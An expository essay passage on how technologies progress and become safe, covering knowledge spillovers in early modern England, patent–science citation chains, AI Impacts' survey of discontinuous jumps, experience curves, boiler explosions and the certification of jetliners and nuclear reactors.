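$$\text{innovation} = \frac{\text{similarity to titles from the next 20 years in its field}}{\text{similarity to earlier titles in its field}}$$

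If a navigation manual scored 0.6 for similarity to later manuals and 0.5 for similarity to earlier ones, its ratio would be 1.2. A high ratio means that a title was unlike earlier ones and that later titles resembled it. Each comparison uses only the 20 most similar titles, so irrelevant ones don't affect the result.

The second ratio measures spillovers, meaning how much a title took from the other kind of knowledge. For a technical book, it compares the book with scientific titles from the previous 20 years:

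$$\text{spillover} = \frac{\text{the book's similarity to recent scientific titles}}{\text{similarity of comparable earlier technical books to the same titles}}$$

Koschnick estimated how innovation varied with spillovers among titles from the same field, with a separate adjustment for each year. The result is an elasticity, the percentage difference in innovation that goes with a 1 percent difference in spillovers. There is one for each direction:

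$$\beta_{\text{prop}\to\text{pres}} = \frac{\partial \ln \text{innovation}_{\text{pres}}}{\partial \ln \text{spillover}_{\text{prop}\to\text{pres}}} \qquad \beta_{\text{pres}\to\text{prop}} = \frac{\partial \ln \text{innovation}_{\text{prop}}}{\partial \ln \text{spillover}_{\text{pres}\to\text{prop}}}$$

Mokyr's feedback is positive if both are above zero.

| Period | Propositional to prescriptive | Prescriptive to propositional |
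|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | negative | about zero |
| 1720–1739 | changing sign | about zero |
| 1740–1759 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| 1760–1779 | 0.146 | 0.114 |

In the last period, a practical title with twice the spillovers from propositional knowledge was about 10.6 percent more innovative (2<sup>0.146</sup> ≈ 1.106). A propositional title with twice the spillovers from practical knowledge was about 8 percent more innovative. Before 1720, practical titles that drew more on propositional knowledge were less innovative. Some of them promoted ideas that worked but made no economic sense, such as melting metal with a burning glass.

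To check whether the ratios only reflected a general change in English prose, Koschnick repeated the calculation with spillovers from subjects that shouldn't matter, including poetry, drama and prophecies. None showed the same rise. He then tried every other subject in the catalogue. For 1760–79, none of the 45 comparisons gave as large an effect as the real one in either direction. If all 46 effects were equally likely to be the largest, the chance of this would be 1 in 46, or about 2 percent. For 1740–59, medicine had a larger effect on propositional titles, which isn't surprising because medicine is partly a science. Koschnick also had a modern language model rewrite all the titles in a plainer style. This replaced more than half of the words, but the positive effects after 1740 remained.

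These checks make it unlikely that the change of sign is an accident of style, but its cause is less clear. Better authors may have both read more widely and written more innovative books, in which case the reading needn't have produced the innovation. Koschnick finds that fellows of the Royal Society and members of the Society of Arts drew more on propositional knowledge in their practical works. This fits Mokyr's emphasis on societies, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these were unusually able people.

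The measures are also very noisy. Among eighteenth-century patents, the correlation between the innovation ratio and later citations is only 0.02, so the ratio is almost useless for judging a single patent, although it may still be informative on average. It also can't distinguish an influential idea from an influential mistake. One of the 20 most innovative physics titles is Alexander Ross's criticism of somebody else's theory. The measures also omit secret inventions and whatever mechanics knew but never wrote down.

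Even if the elasticities are right, they only relate spillovers to innovation. They don't show that the innovative titles then produced more spillovers, which would have to happen for the loop to continue. Koschnick's evidence supports Mokyr on when the two kinds of knowledge began to help each other in England. Testing whether this is why growth lasted would require at least a comparison with countries where growth took off later.

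### Patents and papers

Modern patents cite earlier work, which allows a more direct approach. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) summarises a study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations among 4.8 million American patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2013. They gave a patent a distance of 1 if it cites a paper, 2 if it cites a patent that cites a paper, and so on. They measured the distance from papers to patents in the same way.

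Citations link 61 percent of the patents to a paper, either directly or through a chain, and 80 percent of the papers cited at least once are linked to a later patent in the same way. When a patent cites a paper directly, the paper is on average about six years older than the patent application. Indirect links usually span up to 20 years. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that universities and other non-profit institutions produced nearly 80 percent of the papers that patents cite directly, while companies own most of the patents that cite them.

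The chains are weaker evidence of scientific influence than they seem, because a citation in a patent serves mainly to mark out what the inventor can legally claim. In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Sam Arts and Nicola Melluso collect surveys in which inventors said that 50 to 70 percent of the papers their patents cited had not been important to the invention. About half of the citations from one patent to another reflected no influence. Suppose that 40 percent of citations to papers and 50 percent of citations to patents carry some influence, independently of one another. A patent at distance 3 depends on one citation to a paper and two to patents, so the chance that influence passed along the whole chain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Many patents have several chains, which raises the odds, but the 61 percent is clearly not the share of inventions that needed science.

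Citations can also miss real influence. Arts and Melluso cite other surveys in which inventors said which of their patents had relied on research. Between 30 and 65 percent of those patents cited no papers. Arts and Melluso therefore searched 7.7 million patents for phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody", and found at least one in 96 percent of the patents, although only 22 percent cite a paper. This method probably overstates the influence of science, because a phrase can stay in common use long after anybody needs the science behind it.

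The delay looks longer when measured by the phrases, which were on average 46 years old when a patent used them, compared with 10 years for the papers that patents cite in the same data. The six-year lag that Ahmadpoor and Jones found thus measures how recent the literature cited by inventors is, and the ideas they depend on may be much older. Phrases also often pass from patents to papers. Of those that occur in both, 57 percent appeared first in a paper and 43 percent first in a patent. For example, a 1988 company patent introduced interleukin-7, an immune-system protein that nearly a thousand later papers mention.

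Patents that are close to science tend to be worth more. In *Standing on the shoulders of science*, Krieger, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2024) combined the same kind of distance with estimates of how much 1.2 million patents were worth to their owners. The estimates are based on how far the owner's share price moved, beyond what was normal, when the patent office issued the patent. Within the same company, patents that cited a paper directly were worth 5.0 to 18.3 percent more than the others. The range is wide because companies often receive several patents on one day, and it is impossible to tell from the share price which of them investors liked. Patents that cited a paper directly were worth 9.0 to 33.5 percent more than patents at distance 4, and patents at distances 2 and 3 were in between.

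This steady decline is consistent with science making inventions more valuable. But companies may also assign their best people to science-based projects, and Krieger and colleagues find a larger premium at companies that employ scientists as inventors or do their own research. That suggests science is most useful to firms that have already invested in the ability to understand it. This would also explain why published science doesn't benefit all competitors equally, even though any of them can read it.

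### Differences between periods and fields

Technology has developed alongside its science in the sense that each has drawn on the other over decades, but often nobody could explain a technique when it first worked. In England before about 1740, borrowing from propositional knowledge seems not to have helped practical writers on average, although the early steam engine shows that it could help enormously. After 1740 the benefits appear to have gone both ways, but not in every industry. Koschnick finds the strongest association between spillovers from science and innovative patents in engines, food, glass, metallurgy, mining, pottery and ships. He finds no significant association in textiles, the industry that machines changed most, so the spinning machines probably owed more to tinkering than to physics.

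By the twentieth century, engineers in some fields knew from theory which improvements to aim for long before they could make them. Thermodynamics implied that power stations should use hotter steam, but the available metals limited its temperature, and Kline and Rosenberg note that such limits can be raised only slowly. Electricity generation nevertheless had one of the century's highest rates of productivity growth, which came from a long series of small improvements without any sudden major change in the product or the process.

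Recent patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science are the most likely to cite papers, and those for things like locks and envelopes are the least likely. Computer science is a special case because many of its papers show that a method works without explaining why. An inventor who cites one has used published research, but may have obtained only prescriptive knowledge from it.

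## Performance records: how often technologies have jumped

Case histories and patents show where inventions came from, but it takes long performance records to show how often a technology has moved far ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts has searched such records for jumps, meaning gains equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Researchers who study product costs have used different records and mostly found steady improvement.

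### The search for jumps

In 2015 AI Impacts offered bounties for examples of sudden progress. It added examples of its own, then looked for measures with usable data. By April 2020 it had covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Of the 88 such jumps, 39 equalled at least a century.

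Some events set records on several measures at once, so the 88 jumps came from only 63 events. Ten of these events produced a jump of at least a century that was robust, meaning clearly outside the earlier trend. Another five, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The remaining 48 departed from trends so short or irregular that Grace didn't consider the departures remarkable.

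| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload | 351 |
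| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | superconducting temperature | 140 |

Most of the 88 jumps were in measures of only part of what people want from a product. Sixteen trends tracked features such as the size of a ship or the height of a tower, and had 73 of the jumps. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and had two. Three trends approximated overall value, such as the price of books, and had none, although Grace warns that these were especially hard to measure.

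### Two jumps and one that did not happen

Chemists compare explosives by how much TNT would do the same work. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives rose from around 0.5 to around 2 on this scale, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. An early nuclear bomb reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old pace, which is the same order of magnitude as AI Impacts' figure of 7,000 years. If progress is measured linearly instead, the jump is about three million years. The number depends heavily on the choice of scale, but there is a jump on any reasonable scale.

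The bomb was unusual in several ways. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace suggests that by the time people understood the bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build, so there was no long period of small, cheap attempts.

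For the telegraph, AI Impacts measured how quickly a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. The slow 1858 cable would have taken about four hours, compared with nine days by steamship. That cable failed after three weeks, as Korzekwa (2022) notes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. The next working cable, in 1866, was so much faster that it counts as a second jump.

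Yet a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information a line can carry multiplied by the distance, shows no jump of even ten years. It grew smoothly from 1840 to 2015, although it doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards.

Neither deaths from syphilis nor cases of it show a jump of ten years from penicillin, although doctors began using the drug against the disease in the 1940s and American deaths became much rarer around that time. The steepest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The previous drug was already so effective that people called it the "magic bullet", and penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant to take. AI Impacts also looked for a jump in the total burden of treatment, but found only rough evidence. Treatment had been improving quickly before penicillin,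 and not long before it doctors were still using mercury or deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

People could have predicted at least one of the ten large jumps. An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must be travelling at about 7,000 knots when it separates from its engines, or it will fall into the sea. Aircraft in the 1950s flew at a few hundred knots. So unless aircraft came close to that speed first, the first missile to cross the Atlantic was certain to break the speed record by a huge margin, however gradually rockets improved. Grace thinks an observer who tracked the range and speed of rockets could have predicted this.

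Progress also tends to speed up when a technology jumps. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Korzekwa suggests this happens because the first version of a device is usually bad, which leaves many easy improvements. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his proposed patterns is mostly wrong, and he mentions computer hardware as a counterexample, since its progress stayed smooth while the underlying technology changed several times.

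### From a list of jumps to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. People had nominated most of the trends because they suspected a jump, and AI Impacts then favoured the ones with clear measures and available data. The 32 percent is therefore closer to the share of promising suspected jumps that were confirmed when checked than to the share of all technologies that jump. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound, though its researchers may have missed jumps in periods they didn't examine.

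The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by starting from 50 technologies on a general Wikipedia list. Its author read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps, or 24 percent of the list, seemed big. The author guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving about 8 percent of the list. This sample is much fairer, but the judgements are much less rigorous because they rest mostly on encyclopedia articles rather than measurements.

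A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation checked the guess against the eight technologies that both projects had covered, and found that three had large robust jumps. The commenter also pointed out that the list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field has more measures, so there are more chances to find a jump.

Jumps can be rare on each performance measure and still be fairly common in a field with many measures. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, a single measure would have about a 1 percent chance of a jump over ten years, and a field with 20 independent measures would have an 18 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>). Related measures often jump together, which lowers the second figure, and the rate of 0.001 is probably too high for ordinary trends.

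For advanced AI, AI Impacts starts from what it calls an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It reviewed several arguments for expecting more of a jump from AI and found none convincing. One argument was that a developer who builds a single advanced system can quickly run many copies of it. AI Impacts replied that this is true of all software, and that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that people had also copied widely. Copying can make a jump matter more, but it doesn't explain why the first system would be far ahead of its predecessors.

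AI Impacts published this assessment in February 2018, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It kept the wording when it updated the page in May 2020, even though Grace had written by then that jumps, including large ones, were more common than she had thought. "Extremely low" fairly describes 0.1 percent a year on one measure, but not the chance that a whole field will see a jump over several decades. *A prior for technological discontinuities* put that chance at about 30 percent for AI, but described the adjustment as unprincipled.

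### Smooth cost curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls in a regular way as manufacturers gain experience. The relationship is called an experience curve:

$$\text{cost} = a\,x^{-b}$$

Here *x* is the number of units ever made, and *a* and *b* are constants for each product. Every doubling of *x* cuts the cost by the same percentage, which is 20 percent if *b* is 0.32.

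Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, however much the industry produces. This is hard to distinguish in practice from an experience curve, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If cumulative output grows by 25 percent a year, it doubles about every three years, so a 20 percent cost reduction per doubling also produces a steady fall of about 7 percent a year.

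Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other formulas on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

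Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the misses should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with a trend:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The constant *μ* is the average yearly change and *n<sub>t</sub>* is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last shock left the cost, so shocks accumulate and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, about as the model predicted once they allowed for one year's shock tending to carry over into the next. The trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. They also found little sign of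 "heavy tails", which would mean more extreme shocks than a normal bell curve allows.

The logarithm of the price of solar panels fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a typical shock of 0.15. A ten-year jump in a single year would require a fall of 1.1, which would cut the price by two-thirds. That exceeds the expected fall by nearly seven times the typical shock, so in this model it would practically never happen. Aluminium improved by only 0.02 a year, with a typical shock of 0.08. A ten-year jump for aluminium needs a shock just 2.5 times the typical size, which would happen about once in 160 years. Jumps measured in years of progress are therefore much easier to find where progress is slow. This may be one reason old records of ships and buildings contain so many.

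The two collections also contain different kinds of data. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost data were available, mostly for chemicals, plastics and metals. Their records begin only when a product has a price, so they leave out its invention. AI Impacts often used the most extreme object in the world, so one rich or determined person could cause a jump by building an enormous ship. An average cost changes only when much of an industry changes. The results are compatible if sudden gains usually occur on narrow measures and take time to affect the cost of a whole product.

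### Steps in electronic components

A smooth long-term trend can still consist of steps. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets, looking for the S-curve, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) reports that Sood and Tellis instead found steps separated by periods of little improvement. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, each innovation in computing followed its own S-curve, and together these curves produced decades of roughly exponential growth.

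M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for jumps in performance in 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They closely studied 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the value that only the best 1 percent of products exceeded, and they called the highest such value so far the frontier. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26 percent (0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale) as an advance, and grouped advances in consecutive years into one episode.

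Of the 63 episodes, 49 lasted a single observed year, which is 77.8 percent. The share stayed between 72 and 83 percent when M'Hamdi and Jeong moved the threshold anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30. They also asked how much of the improvement over three years came in the first:

$$c = \frac{g_t}{g_t + g_{t+1} + g_{t+2}}$$

Each *g* is one year's rise in the frontier on the logarithmic scale, and year *t* is always a year with an advance. *c* averaged 79.3 percent over 73 such windows, whereas perfectly even progress would give 33 percent.

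Starting every window with an advance pushes this average up, because the years after a good year look poor by comparison even if nothing has slowed down. Suppose a frontier rises by 0.04, 0.05, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.03 in five successive years. Only the third year is an advance, and it accounts for 0.12 of the 0.17 gained in its three-year window, or 71 percent. The windows starting in the first and second years are left out, though they would give 19 and 26 percent. The average over all three windows would be 39 percent, close to the 33 percent that even progress would give.

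A simple model shows how high the figures could be by chance. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's wider set of 204 capabilities, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations (11 percent) were advances. Suppose every year has an 11 percent chance of an advance regardless of what came before, all advances are the same size and nothing improves in between. Then 89 percent of episodes would last one year. The first gain would supply all of the three-year improvement in 79 percent of windows, half in 20 percent and a third in the rest, for an average of 89 percent. The reported figures are lower, but advances may have been more frequent among the 29 capabilities than in the wider set. A yearly chance of 20 percent would give 80 and 81 percent, very close to the reported figures.

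So the two headline figures are what we would expect if substantial advances are uncommon and arrive more or less at random. They don't show that an advance uses up the available improvements and causes a pause. They count against fast, steady growth, because a frontier that rose 30 percent every year would have an advance every year and a first-year share of 33 percent. But they aren't evidence against slow, steady growth, because a frontier that rises 15 percent a year never has an advance by this definition and so contributes no windows.

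The data can also create apparent steps. The frontier is a running record, so it stays flat whenever a year's best products are worse than earlier ones. If some years have too few products to measure, the next gain may cover several years but count as one year's gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge these problems and say that comparisons with smooth growth and with rare random events are still needed.

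Their attempt to predict the advances was less successful than the cost forecasts. When they added twenty facts about the market, such as the number of competing manufacturers, to a model that used only the frontier's own history, its predictions got worse. Forecasters may therefore be able to predict roughly how far a technology will improve over ten years without knowing which year will bring the next big gain.

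### Years and decades

Whether a record looks smooth or stepped depends partly on how often somebody measures performance. Suppose one component's capacity starts at 100 and doubles every fifth year, with no change in between. Another also starts at 100 but grows by 14.9 percent every year.

| | Doubles every fifth year | Grows 14.9 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value after 4 years | 100 | 174 |
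| Value after 5 years | 200 | 200 |
| Value after 10 years | 400 | 400 |
| Value after 20 years | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Advances of more than 26 percent in 20 years | 4 | 0 |

Someone who checked once a decade would see both components quadruple each time and couldn't tell them apart. Yearly figures would show that the first is flat in four years out of five and makes all its progress in the fifth.

Cost records combine a trend with noise, and the noise matters less over longer periods. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, the price of solar panels should rise in about one year out of four despite its downward trend. Over a decade, the chance that the price ends higher than it started is only about 6 percent, even allowing for noise that carries over from year to year.

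Infrequent measurement can also do the opposite and make an acceleration look like a jump. AI Impacts counted the books produced in western Europe at intervals of fifty or a hundred years. After the invention of the printing press, production's doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. At the new rate, production doubled 2.3 times in a century, which would have taken 242 years at the old rate. A researcher with one figure per century would therefore record a jump of 142 years ahead of the old trend, even if production had never risen suddenly. AI Impacts found a similar jump but didn't count it as robust.

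The most useful interval for measuring a jump depends on how quickly the people affected can respond. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* argued that researchers with enough archives can make almost any change look continuous, and that it would be better to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to make decisions about it. European ships grew larger over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs, who hadn't seen the earlier ones.

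## Accident and certification records: what gradual change does for safety

Cornish engineers saved a great deal of coal by raising steam pressure little by little, but high-pressure steam also killed thousands of people on American rivers. Small steps make a technology safer only if people learn about its dangers at least as fast as they add to them, and for decades boiler makers did not learn that fast.

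### Exploding boilers

James Watt thought high-pressure boilers would explode, so he kept his engines to between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines that worked at higher pressures, and American steamboat owners adopted them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson told this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in the IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. The historian Louis Hunter later put the deaths at about 3,270.

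Engineers soon knew a lot about how steam behaved in the cylinder, but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They added safety valves to release steam at a dangerous pressure, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. According to Leveson, this was because the designers didn't understand what caused the explosions, and because they expected operators to be careful even though owners and crews could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

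Crews knew that boilers tended to explode when the water was low. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the main drive shaft powered the water pumps. When the boat stopped, so did the pumps, but the fires kept burning and weakened any metal the water no longer covered. Some people instead thought that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure.

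The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested both theories between 1831 and 1836, with what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Its researchers even blew up boilers in a quarry. They found that neither theory was right and that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure. But according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), the Institute printed only 500 copies of its report outside its own journal, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The findings reached a wide readership only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report and the government printed 10,000 copies of it.

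The U.S. Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838. District judges appointed inspectors when a boat's owner or master asked for one. The owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection, and the law didn't say what a safe boiler was. In 1852 Congress set up a federal inspection service with real standards. Every year, inspectors had to fill each passenger boat's boilers with water at one and a half times their working pressure. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron plate, could work at up to 110 psi and so had to withstand 165. Inspectors rated other boilers by their strength compared with this one. For a thin cylinder, the stress in the metal is

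$$\text{stress} = \frac{\text{pressure} \times \text{diameter}}{2 \times \text{thickness}}$$

so a 48-inch boiler made of the same plate would be as safe at about 96 psi as the standard one was at 110. With a rule like this, an inspector could judge an unfamiliar boiler without waiting to see whether it burst.

Leveson credits the 1852 law with correcting the problem on steamboats. Langlois and colleagues agree that it helped, but they find that boilers on the western rivers had been getting safer for decades. The table shows averages of their yearly estimates.

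| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1832 | 43 | 303 |
| 1833–1842 | 18 | 192 |
| 1843–1852 | 9 | 89 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 | 28 |

The public had good reason not to notice the improvement. Passengers and crew travelled about 50 million miles on these rivers in 1825 and 2 billion in 1852. By these estimates, the risk of an explosion per mile fell by 90%, but the number of explosions rose from about 4 a year to 16.

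Much of the early improvement came from small changes to a settled design. By the late 1830s western builders had agreed on a simple horizontal engine with a row of cylindrical boilers. They then improved its parts, most importantly by adding a separate pump that could feed the boilers while the boat was at the dock. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile averaged 63 percent below the earlier trend, and Langlois and colleagues think the water-pressure tests were probably the main reason. But the new pump spread in the years just before the law, so it may have caused some of the drop.

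The 1852 law didn't cover boilers on land, and these kept exploding. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reported 170 American boiler explosions in the previous year, which killed 259 people. Only 15 of the explosions were in the group that included steamboats and other vessels. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which by then enforced strict standards. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), recounts that a boiler explosion in a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people that year. ASME began work on a national boiler code soon afterwards, when Americans had been using high-pressure steam for about a century.

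### Why tests cannot certify a jetliner

A century of that kind of learning would be unacceptable for passenger jets. Before a new model carries passengers, regulators require evidence that each system whose failure could bring it down will fail no more than once in a billion flight-hours on average. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that no test could provide this evidence.

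The arithmetic is simple if failures happen at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then *e*<sup>−λT</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of achieving it:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

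A hundred aircraft flying continuously would need about 3,400 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

Engineers get around this by duplicating parts. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. Engineers can check the first number in tests and get the second by multiplying. But a flock of birds can stop both engines at once. If just 1 percent of engine failures have a cause that also stops the other engine, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than calculated. The risk depends almost entirely on how often a shared cause stops both engines, which is too rare to measure in a test.

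Tests of single parts can also mislead, because nobody can list every way in which a test differs from real flight. Regulators test engines by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon while they run, and experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Before the 787 entered service, for example, Boeing estimated that the plane's new lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight-hours. In January 2013 this happened twice in two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

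Yet jetliners very rarely crash because something breaks. Downer argues that this is because the industry doesn't really rely on the tests. Manufacturers keep most of a design unchanged from one model to the next, a practice called design stability, so the older models' record of failures and successful use still applies to the new one. They also investigate accidents and near misses at great expense and correct the problems they find. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and new composite materials for decades before putting them into jetliners, even though both would have saved fuel.

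A regulator who knows how often a design has failed, and that the new model is very similar, can predict how often the new one will fail. Reducing the failure rate also requires investigating accidents. Engineers often learn something very specific from a crash, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and that knowledge is of little use once the rivets change.

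Downer also writes that many types of jetliner have flown enough to check even the billion-hour figure, but this claim is doubtful. In *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, the Boeing engineer Benjamin Cosgrove (1994) counted about 11,500 commercial jets in service. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the world fleet would need 87 years to reach three billion hours. Engineers can shorten this time by pooling the records of many types, but only if the types are similar in the ways that matter. Service experience has shown that jetliners are extremely reliable, but it probably hasn't shown that any one system meets the official requirement.

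Design stability also doesn't explain the whole fall in accidents. Cosgrove attributes part of it to better weather forecasts, navigation, air traffic control and training.

### The Comet, Concorde and nuclear reactors

If Downer is right, designs that depart a long way from earlier ones should fail more often, and in ways that tests missed. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jetliner, failed in a way that tests had missed. It flew high enough to need a strongly pressurised cabin, and each flight stretched the cabin slightly. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, after cracks had grown from the corners of openings in the skin. De Havilland had tested a section of fuselage for this, but its engineers had first pressurised the section well beyond its working pressure. That toughened the metal at the corners, so the section lasted far longer than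 a real aircraft.

Cosgrove notes that the Comet was five years ahead of its competitors, but that Boeing and Douglas learned from its accidents and took most of the market. Any company that takes a large step may likewise have failures that its rivals learn from.

Concorde is weaker evidence than Downer suggests. It flew at more than twice the speed of other jetliners, which required new wings, new alloys and an unusual landing gear. It had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, which he says makes it at least ten times less reliable than ordinary designs. But one crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. Even an aircraft that crashes on average once in a million flights would have about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000. Concorde was probably less reliable than ordinary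 designs, as Downer says, but we can't tell by how much.

Downer's main target is nuclear power. Regulators assess reactors much as they officially assess jetliners, by testing parts and multiplying the results, but reactors have no comparable record. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, Downer calculates, their combined hours would be only about a tenth of what is needed. The reactors also differ widely. Some are cooled by pressurised water, some by boiling water and some by gas, each type has several generations, and builders adapt each plant to its site.

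After the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, nuclear experts often said that those designs were poor evidence about the safety of reactors elsewhere. Downer points out that if an accident at one reactor is irrelevant to another, so are its years without an accident. Estimates of the actual rate of serious meltdowns range from one per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600, so a world with 400 reactors should expect one every three to nine years, much more often than official assessments predicted.

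### Trial and error as a policy

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

In 1824, after a steamboat explosion in New York harbour, members of the US House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines on boats. The proposal lapsed with "virtually no information available about steam engines and boilers", according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. By 1852 Congress had plenty of information, but the western economy depended on these engines and a ban would not have been feasible. Congress could still require inspections, because a boiler is easy to test and replace.

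Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are cheap to correct, because he didn't expect better prediction to resolve the dilemma. Small steps often help with both, but they don't help if a product spreads faster than its problems appear. A modest change to a device that ten million people buy in its first year may be harder to undo than a radically new device with a thousand users.

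The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked what he called "trial without error", the rule that nobody may try anything until someone has proved it harmless. He argued that this rule prevents people from learning, because many dangers can be discovered only by trying things, and that it keeps older and more dangerous products in use. He wanted societies to put most of their effort into recovering from surprises, and to prevent harm in advance mainly when they could predict it well.

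Learning from accidents works when a society can tolerate them. The 233 steamboat explosions killed an average of 11 people each, and engineers, inspectors and Congress learned from them over several decades. Nobody could learn reactor safety through a similar series of meltdowns. Leveson, who wanted software engineers to learn from the boilers, calls trial and error a very slow way to gain knowledge and points out that even a few accidents with some modern systems could be disastrous.

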